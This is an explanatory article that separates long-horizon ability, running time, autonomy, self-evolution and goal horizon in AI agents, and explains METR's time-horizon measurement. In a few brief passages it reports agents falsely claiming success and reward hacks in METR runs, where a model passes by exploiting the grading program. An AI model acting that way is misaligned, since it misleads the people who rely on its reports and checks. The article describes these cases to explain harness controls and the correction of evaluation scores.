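# Long-horizon agents, long-running execution, autonomy and self-evolution: how the concepts differ

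## What agents, harnesses and horizons are

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, also takes actions. It searches the web, edits files or runs code, looks at the result and continues until the job is done. Engineers and researchers call such systems long-horizon, long-running, autonomous or self-evolving, often using several of these terms at once, although one doesn't imply the others. A task with many steps may take only ten minutes, and a program may run for years doing only simple things. A system that acts alone or rewrites parts of itself may work on short or long tasks. How far into the future a system's own goals reach is a separate property, and several arguments about AI safety depend on it. The terms for these distinctions come partly from software engineering and partly from reinforcement learning, the branch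 of AI that trains systems by rewarding them.

### The agent loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. Software combines this request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints the README. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times. When the model returns a message with no tool request, such as "I added a diagram", control goes back to the user and that turn of the conversation ends. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks something, a new turn begins,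 and its prompt contains everything from the previous turn.

In Codex each of these calls is stateless. The software sends the history again every time, so the provider's server doesn't need to store the previous call. Any continuity between calls therefore comes from stored text. That text keeps growing, but the model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in one call, input and output together. When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items.

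Compaction can discard information that matters later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes another approach, which the company built for agents that run on its Claude models. The system keeps a complete log of events outside the context window, and software can fetch earlier parts of it on demand. Anthropic uses the term "context engineering" for choosing what goes into the window.

The software that does all this around the model is the harness. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, follows the word from horse tack to the test harness of ordinary programming, then to the evaluation harness, which runs an AI system through a set of standard tasks and grades it. Both older senses survive, so a "harness" in a paper on benchmarks may well be the grading software. An agent harness differs in that it acts while the work is going on. de Macedo proposes four conditions,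 each necessary and all four together sufficient:

- a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation;
- tools through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself;
- active management of what enters and leaves the context window;
- at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model's obedience.

He argues for each condition by considering what happens when it is removed. The model answers once and stops if there is no loop, and an agent can falsely report success without being caught if there is no control. The test is fairly strict, since a loop with tools that puts its whole history into the context window fails the third condition. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness much more loosely, as all the code, configuration and execution logic other than the model.

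Writers also disagree about where the agent ends. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" for the same thing. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the agent as a process that may include many model calls and outside actions, and a single call as the simplest case. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the agent, which is the model together with the prompting that turns its outputs into actions, from the harness, which is the software around it.

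It is better to keep the agent and the harness separate when working out which of them a result reflects. Chen and colleagues report a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. The right harness also changes with the model. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so they added resets to the harness to prevent this. The later Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, which made the resets unnecessary. In the narrower usage, an agent is a model that chooses actions in a loop, receives their results and continues towards an objective. The harness runs the loop, executes the tools, stores the state and handles failures.

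### Episodes and sessions

Chen and colleagues define an episode as one complete attempt at a task, from a defined start to success, failure or time-out. They define a session as one continuous period of interaction between an agent and a user (or a program that stands in for the user), with limits set by the interface. They add that a session can contain several episodes and an episode can span several sessions. Someone who opens a coding assistant, has it fix two bugs and then closes it has had one session with two episodes. If the same person starts a large database migration on Monday and the agent finishes it on Wednesday, after two restarts, that is one episode spread over three sessions. The agent can continue the episode across sessions only if something saves the state in between. Confusing the two terms causes problems in research on memory, where "long-term" sometimes means beyond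 the episode and sometimes beyond the session.

Anthropic's engineers use "session" for something slightly different, the log itself. In their design, if a harness crashes in the middle of a task, a new one can start, read the log and resume from the last event. The attempt can therefore continue after the process that began it has ended. Anyone who reports that an agent "ran for three days" should say whether the process or the attempt lasted that long.

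### The horizon in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats time as a series of numbered steps. At each step the agent observes something, acts and receives a numerical reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts problems by their horizon. A finite-horizon problem lasts a fixed number of steps, T. An episodic problem lasts until the agent reaches a final state. In a problem that never ends, the agent maximises either its average reward or a discounted sum of rewards.

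Discounting means that later rewards count for less. The agent maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the next one, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 1/0.01, or 100 steps. An endless stream of rewards of 1 is then worth exactly 100, the same as a hundred such rewards without discounting. Chen, Ross and Youssef (2024), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, note that this quantity plays the part in performance bounds that the fixed number of steps plays in finite-horizon problems.

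With γ = 0.99, rewards lose weight gradually, without a cutoff at step 100. A reward at that step still has about 37% of its full weight, and one at step 500 has under 1%. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount more intuitively, as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1−γ of ending at the next step. At a 1% chance per step, it lasts 100 steps on average. Sources differ on what to call 1/(1−γ). *General Discounting versus Average Reward* calls it the "quasi-horizon" and uses "effective horizon" for the point beyond which only half of the total weight remains, which here comes after 69 steps.

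All of these are counts of steps, and a step can take any amount of time. In one of Murphy's examples, γ = 0.95 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the effective horizon of 20 steps is two seconds. If the same agent acted once a day, the horizon would be 20 days.

Even in the mathematics, then, "horizon" covers two things. T is how long the activity lasts, while γ sets how far ahead the agent seeks rewards. Murphy calls an agent with γ = 0 myopic because it pursues only its immediate reward. On a task that never ends, such an agent would act forever without looking even one step ahead. γ is a setting in the objective that the designers chose, so we cannot infer from it which goals, if any, a trained language model ends up with.

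Researchers studying language-model agents have since defined two more horizons. Chen, Wang and Qu define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions from start to completion, regardless of who attempts it. The research organisation METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

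### The properties side by side

The table gives each property an example that has it and has little of the rest.

| Property | What has it | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | A task | Dependent decisions from start to finish | A chess program in a five-minute game: dozens of moves, each resting on the last, while a person checks and enters every one |
| Running time | A process | Hours, days, years | A mail server for a moderated list: it runs for years, handles a message in a few steps and sends none until a moderator releases it |
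| Autonomy | An arrangement between a system and people | No agreed unit; one candidate is the share of actions that nobody approves | A driverless car that crosses a car park in one minute with nobody watching |
| Self-evolution | A system over time | No agreed unit; one candidate is the number of lasting changes | An evolutionary search that tries random variants of its own settings for one short round and keeps the best, if an engineer agrees |
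| Goal horizon | A system's own goals | Time from now until the outcomes that count | A forestry program that recommends, in one calculation, the tree that will give the most timber in eighty years |

The examples are not entirely clear-cut. The car makes few decisions if we count turns and stops, but thousands if we count steering corrections. Any figure for a task horizon depends on that choice, and the definition in *The Horizon Gap* does not specify which to count. The row on autonomy uses the word to mean how far a system acts without human involvement, but it is disputed whether this depends on what the system can do or on what people permit. Somebody gave the forestry program its objective, and it is doubtful whether the program has goals of its own in the sense that matters for AI safety. It still shows that a system can have a distant objective without a long task or a long life.

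Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish a task's horizon from two other properties that people confuse with it, long context and long-term memory. Long context is a property of the model and refers to how much text it can take in at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system and refers to whether information survives from one step or session to another. An assistant that remembers a user's taste in restaurants has long-term memory but may never face a long task. A harness that summarises heavily can take a model with a small context window through a task of very many steps, though it risks losing a detail it needs.

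### An older separation

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions of "agent" then in use and found no general agreement, long before language models could act. One definition required persistence, another reasoning, and another dialogue and negotiation. One was so broad that every program met it if "sensing" and "acting" were read generously.

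Franklin and Graesser's own definition is meant to cover the broadest class of agents. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program, their test case, fails because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then lies idle until it is called again. A spell checker that a writer runs at the end fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors the typing and corrects as it goes might qualify. A thermostat also qualifies, which Franklin and Graesser accept as a risk of defining anything.

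Since a class with thermostats in it is too large to be of much use, they divide it by properties and list nine:

- reactive: responds in good time to changes in the environment;
- autonomous: "exercises control over its own actions";
- goal-oriented: does more than respond to the environment;
- temporally continuous: "is a continuously running process";
- communicative: exchanges information with other agents, perhaps including people;
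- learning: changes its behaviour in the light of experience;
- mobile: can move itself from one machine to another;
- flexible: does not follow a script;
- character: has a believable personality and emotional state.

By their definition, every autonomous agent has the first four properties, though the printed version of Franklin and Graesser adds that those four together do not make up the definition. The other five are optional, and each combination defines a subclass, such as mobile agents that learn. They also sketch a taxonomy, like those used in biology, that divides agents into biological, robotic and computational. Computational agents are divided into software agents and artificial life, and software agents include task-specific agents, entertainment agents and computer viruses.

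Running continuously, being autonomous, having goals and learning were therefore four separate entries in a table thirty years ago. This supports separating the concepts, but less than it may seem to, because every agent in their class has the first three properties and only learning varies. Systems that have only some of those three fall outside the class.

The older sense of "autonomous" also differs from the present one. Franklin and Graesser imagine an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it, so it consults George before every action and then obeys. They treat it as a borderline case but still count it as autonomous, because consulting George is its own agenda. Measured by human involvement, it has no autonomy. One of the definitions they review, by Wooldridge and Jennings, combines both senses by saying that agents work without direct human intervention and have some control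 over their own actions and internal state.

Two rows of the modern table have no counterpart in the 1996 list. One is how far ahead an agent's goals lie, since "goal-oriented" means only that the agent has goals. The other is task horizon, which there is a better reason to leave out, because Franklin and Graesser hold that tasks do not define software agents, and the number of steps is a property of the task.

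## How papers of 2026 define a long-horizon agent

Franklin and Graesser left tasks out of their definition of an agent. Papers on language-model agents now treat the length of the task as central, but they disagree about what that length is a property of. Suppose, for example, that a company wants to move an application of 400 source files from one database to another. The files depend on each other, so a choice about date formats in the third file constrains what an agent can do in the two-hundredth. The job takes about 2,000 decisions, and an agent completes it in 30 sessions over three weeks.

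### Horizon as a property of the task

The migration has a horizon of 2,000 under Chen and colleagues' definition in *The Horizon Gap*, no matter who attempts it. This definition is useful in practice because researchers can set the horizon before any agent starts. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* does this with tasks that share the same decision rules and reasoning structure and differ only in the number of actions needed to succeed.

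The count still depends on the tools available. If the agent has a command that rewrites every date field in the application, dozens of decisions become one. Chen and colleagues allow for this by defining the horizon by the task and its environment together. Two evaluations of the same migration may therefore measure different horizons if they give the agent different tools.

Papers also don't agree on when a task becomes long. *LongHorizonUI*, which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, counts a task as long if it takes more than 15 steps. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) contains 138 tasks based on everyday uses of AI, which take an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens. These figures are hard to compare because one step may be a mouse click, while one tool call may run a whole test suite.

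*OpenLoopEvolve* (2026) defines long-horizon tasks without a numerical threshold. It calls a task long-horizon if a single model output cannot reliably solve it without interaction, and if it takes several consecutive decisions that depend on the state left by earlier ones. Whether a task is long-horizon therefore depends partly on the model. One model may need repeated testing to write a small program that a better model might write in a single attempt, and the task would then not be long-horizon for the better model.

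### Horizon as an ability of model and harness

*Towards Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a survey, starts from the complaint that the field has no shared definition and that writers use "self-evolving" and "autonomous" interchangeably for such agents. By its definition, a long-horizon agent plans far ahead, acts in real-world settings, puts right its own errors and changes its approach as the work goes on. Formally, it treats long-horizon agency as a "harness-coupled decision process". SourcePulse's *Awesome-Long-Horizon-Agents*, a summary of the survey's online reading list, gives the formula:

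Agent = π_θ ⊕ H

Here π_θ is the policy, the rule by which a model with weights θ chooses its next action. H is the harness (not a horizon), and ⊕ joins the two. The formula has no term for length. It defines the ability as a property of the whole system, so the model from our migration might be a long-horizon agent only if its harness saves its progress.

The survey distinguishes this ability from three related concepts, most clearly from long-running execution. *迈向长程智能体，人大高瓴发布149页全景综述* (2026), an account of the survey by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart), states that running for a long time is not the same as having long-horizon ability. The ability depends on whether the agent can keep acting effectively along a long chain of dependent decisions, however much time and computing power it uses.

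*Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, 2026) reports on business workflows of more than 200 steps. With the model unchanged, a new harness raised the share of cases that finished unattended from 50% to 100% on a set of 120, and the time from start to finish fell from 440 minutes to 159. The system got better at long tasks while running for less time. An agent can also run for longer without getting better. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) has a heading that reads "Durable is not the same as correct", and software that restarts an agent after every crash can keep a mistaken plan going for weeks.

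Autonomy is harder to separate, because the survey's definition requires agents to recover from their own mistakes, which takes some independence. If an engineer finds every mistake in the migration and reconstructs the lost state each morning, the model and harness don't meet the definition, even though the migration gets done. Permission to act alone is clearly a different matter, since the engineer could approve each of the migration's 2,000 decisions without making the chain any shorter.

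The survey lists self-evolution among seven ways to improve the model, alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On this view, self-evolution is one way to get better at long tasks, and an agent may be good at them without it.

The survey then sorts tasks into three levels, H1 to H3, and pairs each with an ability, C1 to C3. Each ability builds on the one before.

| Level | Task | Ability | In the example |
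|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Fits in one context window but takes a chain of dependent decisions | C1: plan, act, observe and correct | Converting one file and fixing the errors that its tests reveal |
| H2 | Far exceeds one window or session, often lasting hours or days | C2: also keep memory, save checkpoints and resume after interruptions | The whole migration, in 30 sessions |
| H3 | A continuing stream of tasks under an overall goal, which requires persistent running | C3: also build reusable skills, generalise from experience and keep improving | Looking after all the company's databases, with this migration as one job |

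These are levels of task, but the line between H1 and H2 depends on the model's context window. A job that generates two million tokens of history is H2 for a model with a one-million-token window and H1 for a model with a three-million-token window. Chen and colleagues use almost the same three divisions but describe them as places where the horizon is "carried": within one context, within one task through a harness, or persistently across tasks and sessions. That description seems better, because the migration still has its 2,000 decisions when a new model comes out, and only the place where its state is stored changes.

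### Horizon and autonomy as two axes

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) treats horizon and autonomy as separate axes. Autonomy is the share of decisions that an agent makes without a person. Horizon is the length of the trajectory, or sequence of actions, that the agent must sustain to reach its goal. The paper allows horizon to be measured in actions, tokens, or clock time at a given rate of action.

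This horizon depends partly on the agent. A wordy agent needs more tokens than a terse one for the same migration, and agents can differ even more in clock time. At one action a minute, 2,000 actions take about 33 hours, and at ten a minute, a little over three. Comparisons of agents by this measure should therefore count actions, since otherwise slower agents will score higher.

Nijkamp and colleagues care less about the size of the horizon than about what the trajectory outlasts. They name four limits:

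- the model's context window;
- the lifetime of a process or session;
- the interval at which a person attends;
- the time until some component fails.

The migration passes all four because its history outgrows the context window, its sessions end, the engineers go home at night, and at some point the test server crashes. A person handles these problems when autonomy is low, for instance by starting a new session and pasting in a summary, but the harness has to handle them when autonomy is high. The axes are defined independently, but together they determine what the software must provide.

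The paper covers only one corner of the diagram, where agents are highly autonomous and all four limits are far shorter than the horizon. An agent that did the same migration with an engineer at its side would have an equally long horizon, but the architecture is not meant for that kind of agent.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, similarly separates horizon from autonomy and adds the type of environment as another dimension. It calls autonomy a "multiplier on harness requirements". A longer horizon mostly makes it harder to manage context, stored state and control, while greater autonomy mostly strains verification, logging and recovery. So if an agent fails the migration when left alone but succeeds when someone checks each step, the likely weakness is in verification, and a larger context window probably won't fix it.

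Measuring autonomy as the share of decisions an agent makes alone doesn't account for how important each decision is. An agent that makes 1,980 of the 2,000 decisions alone scores 99%, even if the other 20 include the choice of database, the budget and the date the old system goes offline.

### Agents defined by delegated work

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a work agent by delegation. The agent consists of a model and a harness, and it pursues an objective that somebody has delegated to it, within stated constraints and permissions. A person or program can then assess the outcome against the task's requirements. The definition does not depend on duration, so even a system that answers one question from supplied material qualifies if someone delegated the task and checks the answer.

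Xu and colleagues use "work persistence" instead of length, which concerns when the agent's responsibility ends. Responsibility can end on delivery, or it can continue because people must still approve the result or because later events may reopen the work.

This definition divides the migration differently from the others. If the company asks for a converted application that passes its tests, the agent's responsibility ends on delivery, so persistence is low despite the 2,000 decisions. If the company instead asks the agent to keep the two databases consistent until the old one goes offline next year, the agent might act only five times, but its responsibility lasts for months, so persistence is high even though the task horizon is short.

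Work persistence may be the more useful of the two for a manager or a regulator, because it focuses on who asked for the work and when the agent's mandate expires. It helps little in predicting whether the agent will succeed, because it doesn't measure how many decisions have to be right.

### Whether level H3 brings self-evolution back

The survey's separation of long-horizon ability from self-evolution runs into trouble at H3. Suppose the agent finishes the migration and saves a rule for the next one, "convert the date fields first". It has made a lasting change to its own instructions, which is self-evolution in the broad sense that covers memory, instructions, tools, code and weights. C3 requires exactly this. (C2 doesn't, if the agent's checkpoints serve only the current job and it discards them at the end.)

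Researchers already use the word this way. In *PILOT in the Loop*, Jiang (2026) describes a harness in which a supervisor watches a worker agent and turns its procedures and failures into reusable skills and memory, while the models' weights stay frozen. Jiang calls this process "live self-evolution". In the self-improvement tests, the harness gained 14.6 percentage points with GLM-5.1 and 12.4 with Kimi-K2.6.

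Nijkamp and colleagues describe something very similar but call it "accumulation, not learning", because no weights changed. In a ten-day run, their agent reproduced a published machine-learning result while a person checked in once a day. At one point a worker stopped watching a job before it had finished, which risked leaving a machine idle. The agent first added a rule to every worker's instructions. When the failure happened again, the remedy became a guard in the harness that stops a worker from ending its turn while its job is unfinished, and the failure did not recur.

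The survey's distinction could hold if "self-evolution" meant only changes to the model's weights, as its inclusion in the list of training methods suggests. But then PILOT's self-evolution wouldn't count. 机器之心 also describes the survey's self-evolution category as a move from sorting through past experience offline to improving online, which is hard to tell apart from C3.

I think a better fix would be to remove improvement from the definition of the top level. *The Horizon Gap* defines its counterpart to H3 this way, requiring only that something persist across tasks and sessions. An agent that manages all of a company's databases must remember which ones it has already moved, but it doesn't need to get better at moving them. With fixed skills and accurate records, it could do the job for years at the same quality.

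Improvement could also come from people. Wang's system keeps its workflow definitions and domain knowledge outside the model. Updates to them take effect only after a regression check shows that nothing has got worse and a person approves them.

Levels H1 and H2 do not include self-evolution, but any agent with the full H3 ability is self-evolving in the broad sense. H3 also requires persistent running, which makes it less distinct from long-running execution. A self-evolving agent does not have to be a long-horizon agent, however. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) separates short-horizon from long-horizon evaluation, which would make little sense if every self-evolving agent were a long-horizon one.

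### What happens when only the harness changes

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tests whether changing the harness alone changes the results, as it should if long-horizon ability belongs to the model and harness together. According to the paper, ordinary harnesses keep the work, the record of progress and the judgement of whether the work is finished in one growing context, where a false report of success can cause errors in every later step. The proposed harness splits these jobs among a manager, an executor and an auditor. The manager keeps the record and chooses the next subtask, which the executor attempts with a fresh context. The auditor, which can inspect the environment but not alter it, then checks what happened, and only facts that pass this check enter the record.

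| Model | Benchmark | Before | With LongHorizon-Harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% | 28.9 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Part of OSWorld 2.0 | 20.0% | 34.3% | 14.3 |

These are large gains for a change that leaves the models' weights alone. Someone who saw only the 51.8% and the 80.7% might well guess that they came from different generations of model. But even with the harness, Qwen still failed more than nine tasks in ten on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, although its score nearly tripled. Some of the gain may also come from the extra computation needed to audit every round, which a plain loop doesn't do.

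"Only the harness" also needs a qualification. According to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, the package works with Claude Code, Codex and other existing agents, and provides a loop around them. Those products already have their own harnesses, so such a setup changes only an outer layer, and the inner harness contributes to both scores.

Other designs confirm that the choice of harness affects performance, sometimes for the worse. In *StateHarness* (Zhang, 2026), a coding agent records its current hypothesis, decisions and unfinished work, and searches for other parts of the project that a change may affect. On five software tasks, the average reward rose from 0.427 to 0.576, above that of LongHorizon-Harness and at a much lower running cost. On another benchmark, the agent fixed more bugs (39.5%, up from 35.1%) but also broke more things that had worked before. In Salesforce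 AI Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents with unchanged models got worse at tasks they had previously solved when the harness gained new tools, skills or specialist agents. The largest drop on the benchmark's measure of retention was 34.7%.

How much of an agent's long-horizon ability comes from its model is, according to Chen and colleagues, one of the field's most consequential open measurement problems. Osmani's rough answer in *Long-running Agents* is that staying coherent, planning and recovering from mistakes depend mostly on the quality of the model, while keeping a process going for hours or days depends mostly on the harness. The results of LongHorizon-Harness are evidence against the first claim, because better record-keeping and checking improved task success with the same model.

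There may be no single share to find. Liu reports that proprietary models do better in their own makers' software, such as Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's agent toolkit. In an invented example, model A scores 60 in its own harness and 45 in model B's, while B scores 55 in its own harness and 40 in A's. Moving from B's harness to A's raises A's score by 15 points and lowers B's by 15, so adding a fixed number of points for each model and each harness can't reproduce all four scores.

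A long-task score therefore measures a model and its harness together. In its report on governing harnesses, the United Nations University (UNU) also recommends understanding agents' capability at the level of this pairing. A customer with a better harness than the one the developer tested may get considerably more out of the same model.

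## How METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known score for models and harnesses on long tasks. It measures a task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it, rather than by the number of steps. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, which means it expected GPT-5 to succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take skilled people that long. GPT-5 might finish such a task much faster.

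### From timed humans to a curve

The method starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, uses 228 tasks. The shortest take a human about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that checks whether the result passes.

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, reports that METR has no usable timing for 29% of the tasks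 and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

The AI then attempts each task alone, usually six or eight times, and every attempt ends in a pass or a failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also look for reward hacks, which are runs in which the AI passed by exploiting the grading program instead of doing the task. They then correct the scores.

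A model needs a harness, which METR calls a scaffold, to attempt the tasks, and the choice of harness affects the measured time horizon. When METR ran the same tasks on new evaluation software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes are within the error bars, though GPT-4o's drop in average score was statistically significant.

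Each run also has a limit on tokens and time. If the limit stops an agent that would have finished, the run counts as a failure, so a limit that is too low reduces the horizon. METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, but the horizon still depends partly on the limit, and the same model may complete longer tasks with ten times as many tokens. Extra tokens help only if the agent was still making progress when it ran out, not if it stopped early with a wrong answer.

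METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve along which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR, gives a formula that simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If t equals h, then t/h is 1 and p is one half. In terms of logarithms, the same formula is

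ln(p/(1−p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

so each doubling of human time reduces the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

A program finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks closely resemble each other, so METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of sixteen tasks therefore has as much total weight as four unrelated tasks.

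The length of task that an AI completes with any other probability p follows from the same two numbers:

length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, or roughly 12 hours. Suppose β is 0.6, which is about right for that model. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
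|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can fail one in five tasks that take a person just over an hour. If β were 1, the 50% horizon would still be 12 hours, but the 80% horizon would be three hours.

Because METR fits one curve to tasks of every length, failures on very easy tasks can distort the estimate for long ones. Barry altered Opus 4.6's record so that it never failed a task of under 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the record, a steeper curve now fitted best, so the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. He found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

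A 50% success rate is also an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the tasks in that last group.

Many jobs need much higher reliability than 80%, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Kwa, one of the method's main developers, estimates in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Almost none of the tasks could be flawed. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

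### Why a thousand short tasks are not a long one

Kwa describes the time horizon of AI agents as "the amount of serial human labor they can replace" at a 50% success rate. METR says it is not how long an AI can act autonomously. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. For example, a person may write a program in stages and test each one, while an agent often writes it all at once.

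An agent can work for a long time without doing what METR counts as a long task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could do them in parallel. It treats searching ten million words for a few facts the same way. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

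The dependence between steps matters because one error can make the whole task fail. Suppose an agent gets each item right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. In a batch of 1,000 separate items, it gets about one wrong (1,000 × 0.001). If the items are instead steps in a chain, where each step needs the one before it and the agent can't recover from an error, it completes the chain only if all 1,000 steps go right. The chance of that is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

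The chance of a flawless batch is also 37%, but a single error still leaves 999 good results in the batch and none in the chain. If reliability falls to 99% per item, the batch loses about ten items, while the chain succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

Repairing errors can improve success on long tasks as much as avoiding them. If an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error. It then completes a 1,000-step chain about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000), although the model makes as many mistakes as before. A harness that checks each step could therefore make a large difference on long tasks and hardly any on a batch of independent ones.

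A time horizon can't be converted into an error rate by assuming that a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of human work. Under that assumption, success would fall exponentially with task length, as (1/2)^(t/h), where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon, which for Opus 4.6 is nearly four hours. METR's fit puts it at a little over one hour, so success falls off much more gradually than it would at a constant error rate.

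The reason seems to be that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if only human time mattered and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. The choice of curve matters less on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits both an exponential and METR's logistic curve and gets much the same ranking of models, with horizons of the same order of magnitude. It treats the horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark, without any underlying theory of how models solve problems. That seems right for METR's tasks too. The chain explains why dependence makes long tasks hard, but a 12-hour horizon doesn't imply any particular error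 rate per step.

### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses new, harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. METR now estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested.

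METR's original estimate in March 2025 was a doubling every seven months or so. We might conclude that progress has become twice as fast, but the doubling time depends heavily on the starting date and the choice of tasks. METR had already published these estimates in January 2026:

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old estimates for the earliest models) |
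| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than in the trend since 2019 but longer than the 89 days in the last row. Growth from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings, which is one every 4.2 months over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026. This check is rough because the two endpoints come from different sets of tasks, but it supports a recent doubling time of around four months.

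The measured growth is much better established than any extrapolation of it. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's earlier data. The models fitted equally well and gave similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. Kwa points out that in a well-known forecasting model, changing a single assumption about how growth in the time horizon speeds up can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

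The 27 hours also don't apply to work that depends on judgement. METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the curve requires each task to be graded as passed or failed, and a program can't grade such tasks that way.

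### Errors in the human times

The method depends on knowing how long tasks take people, but METR often doesn't know this for the longest tasks. The January 2026 set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. By one method, correcting for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though Barry can't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. When he capped every task at eight hours, recent horizons fell by only 10–15%.

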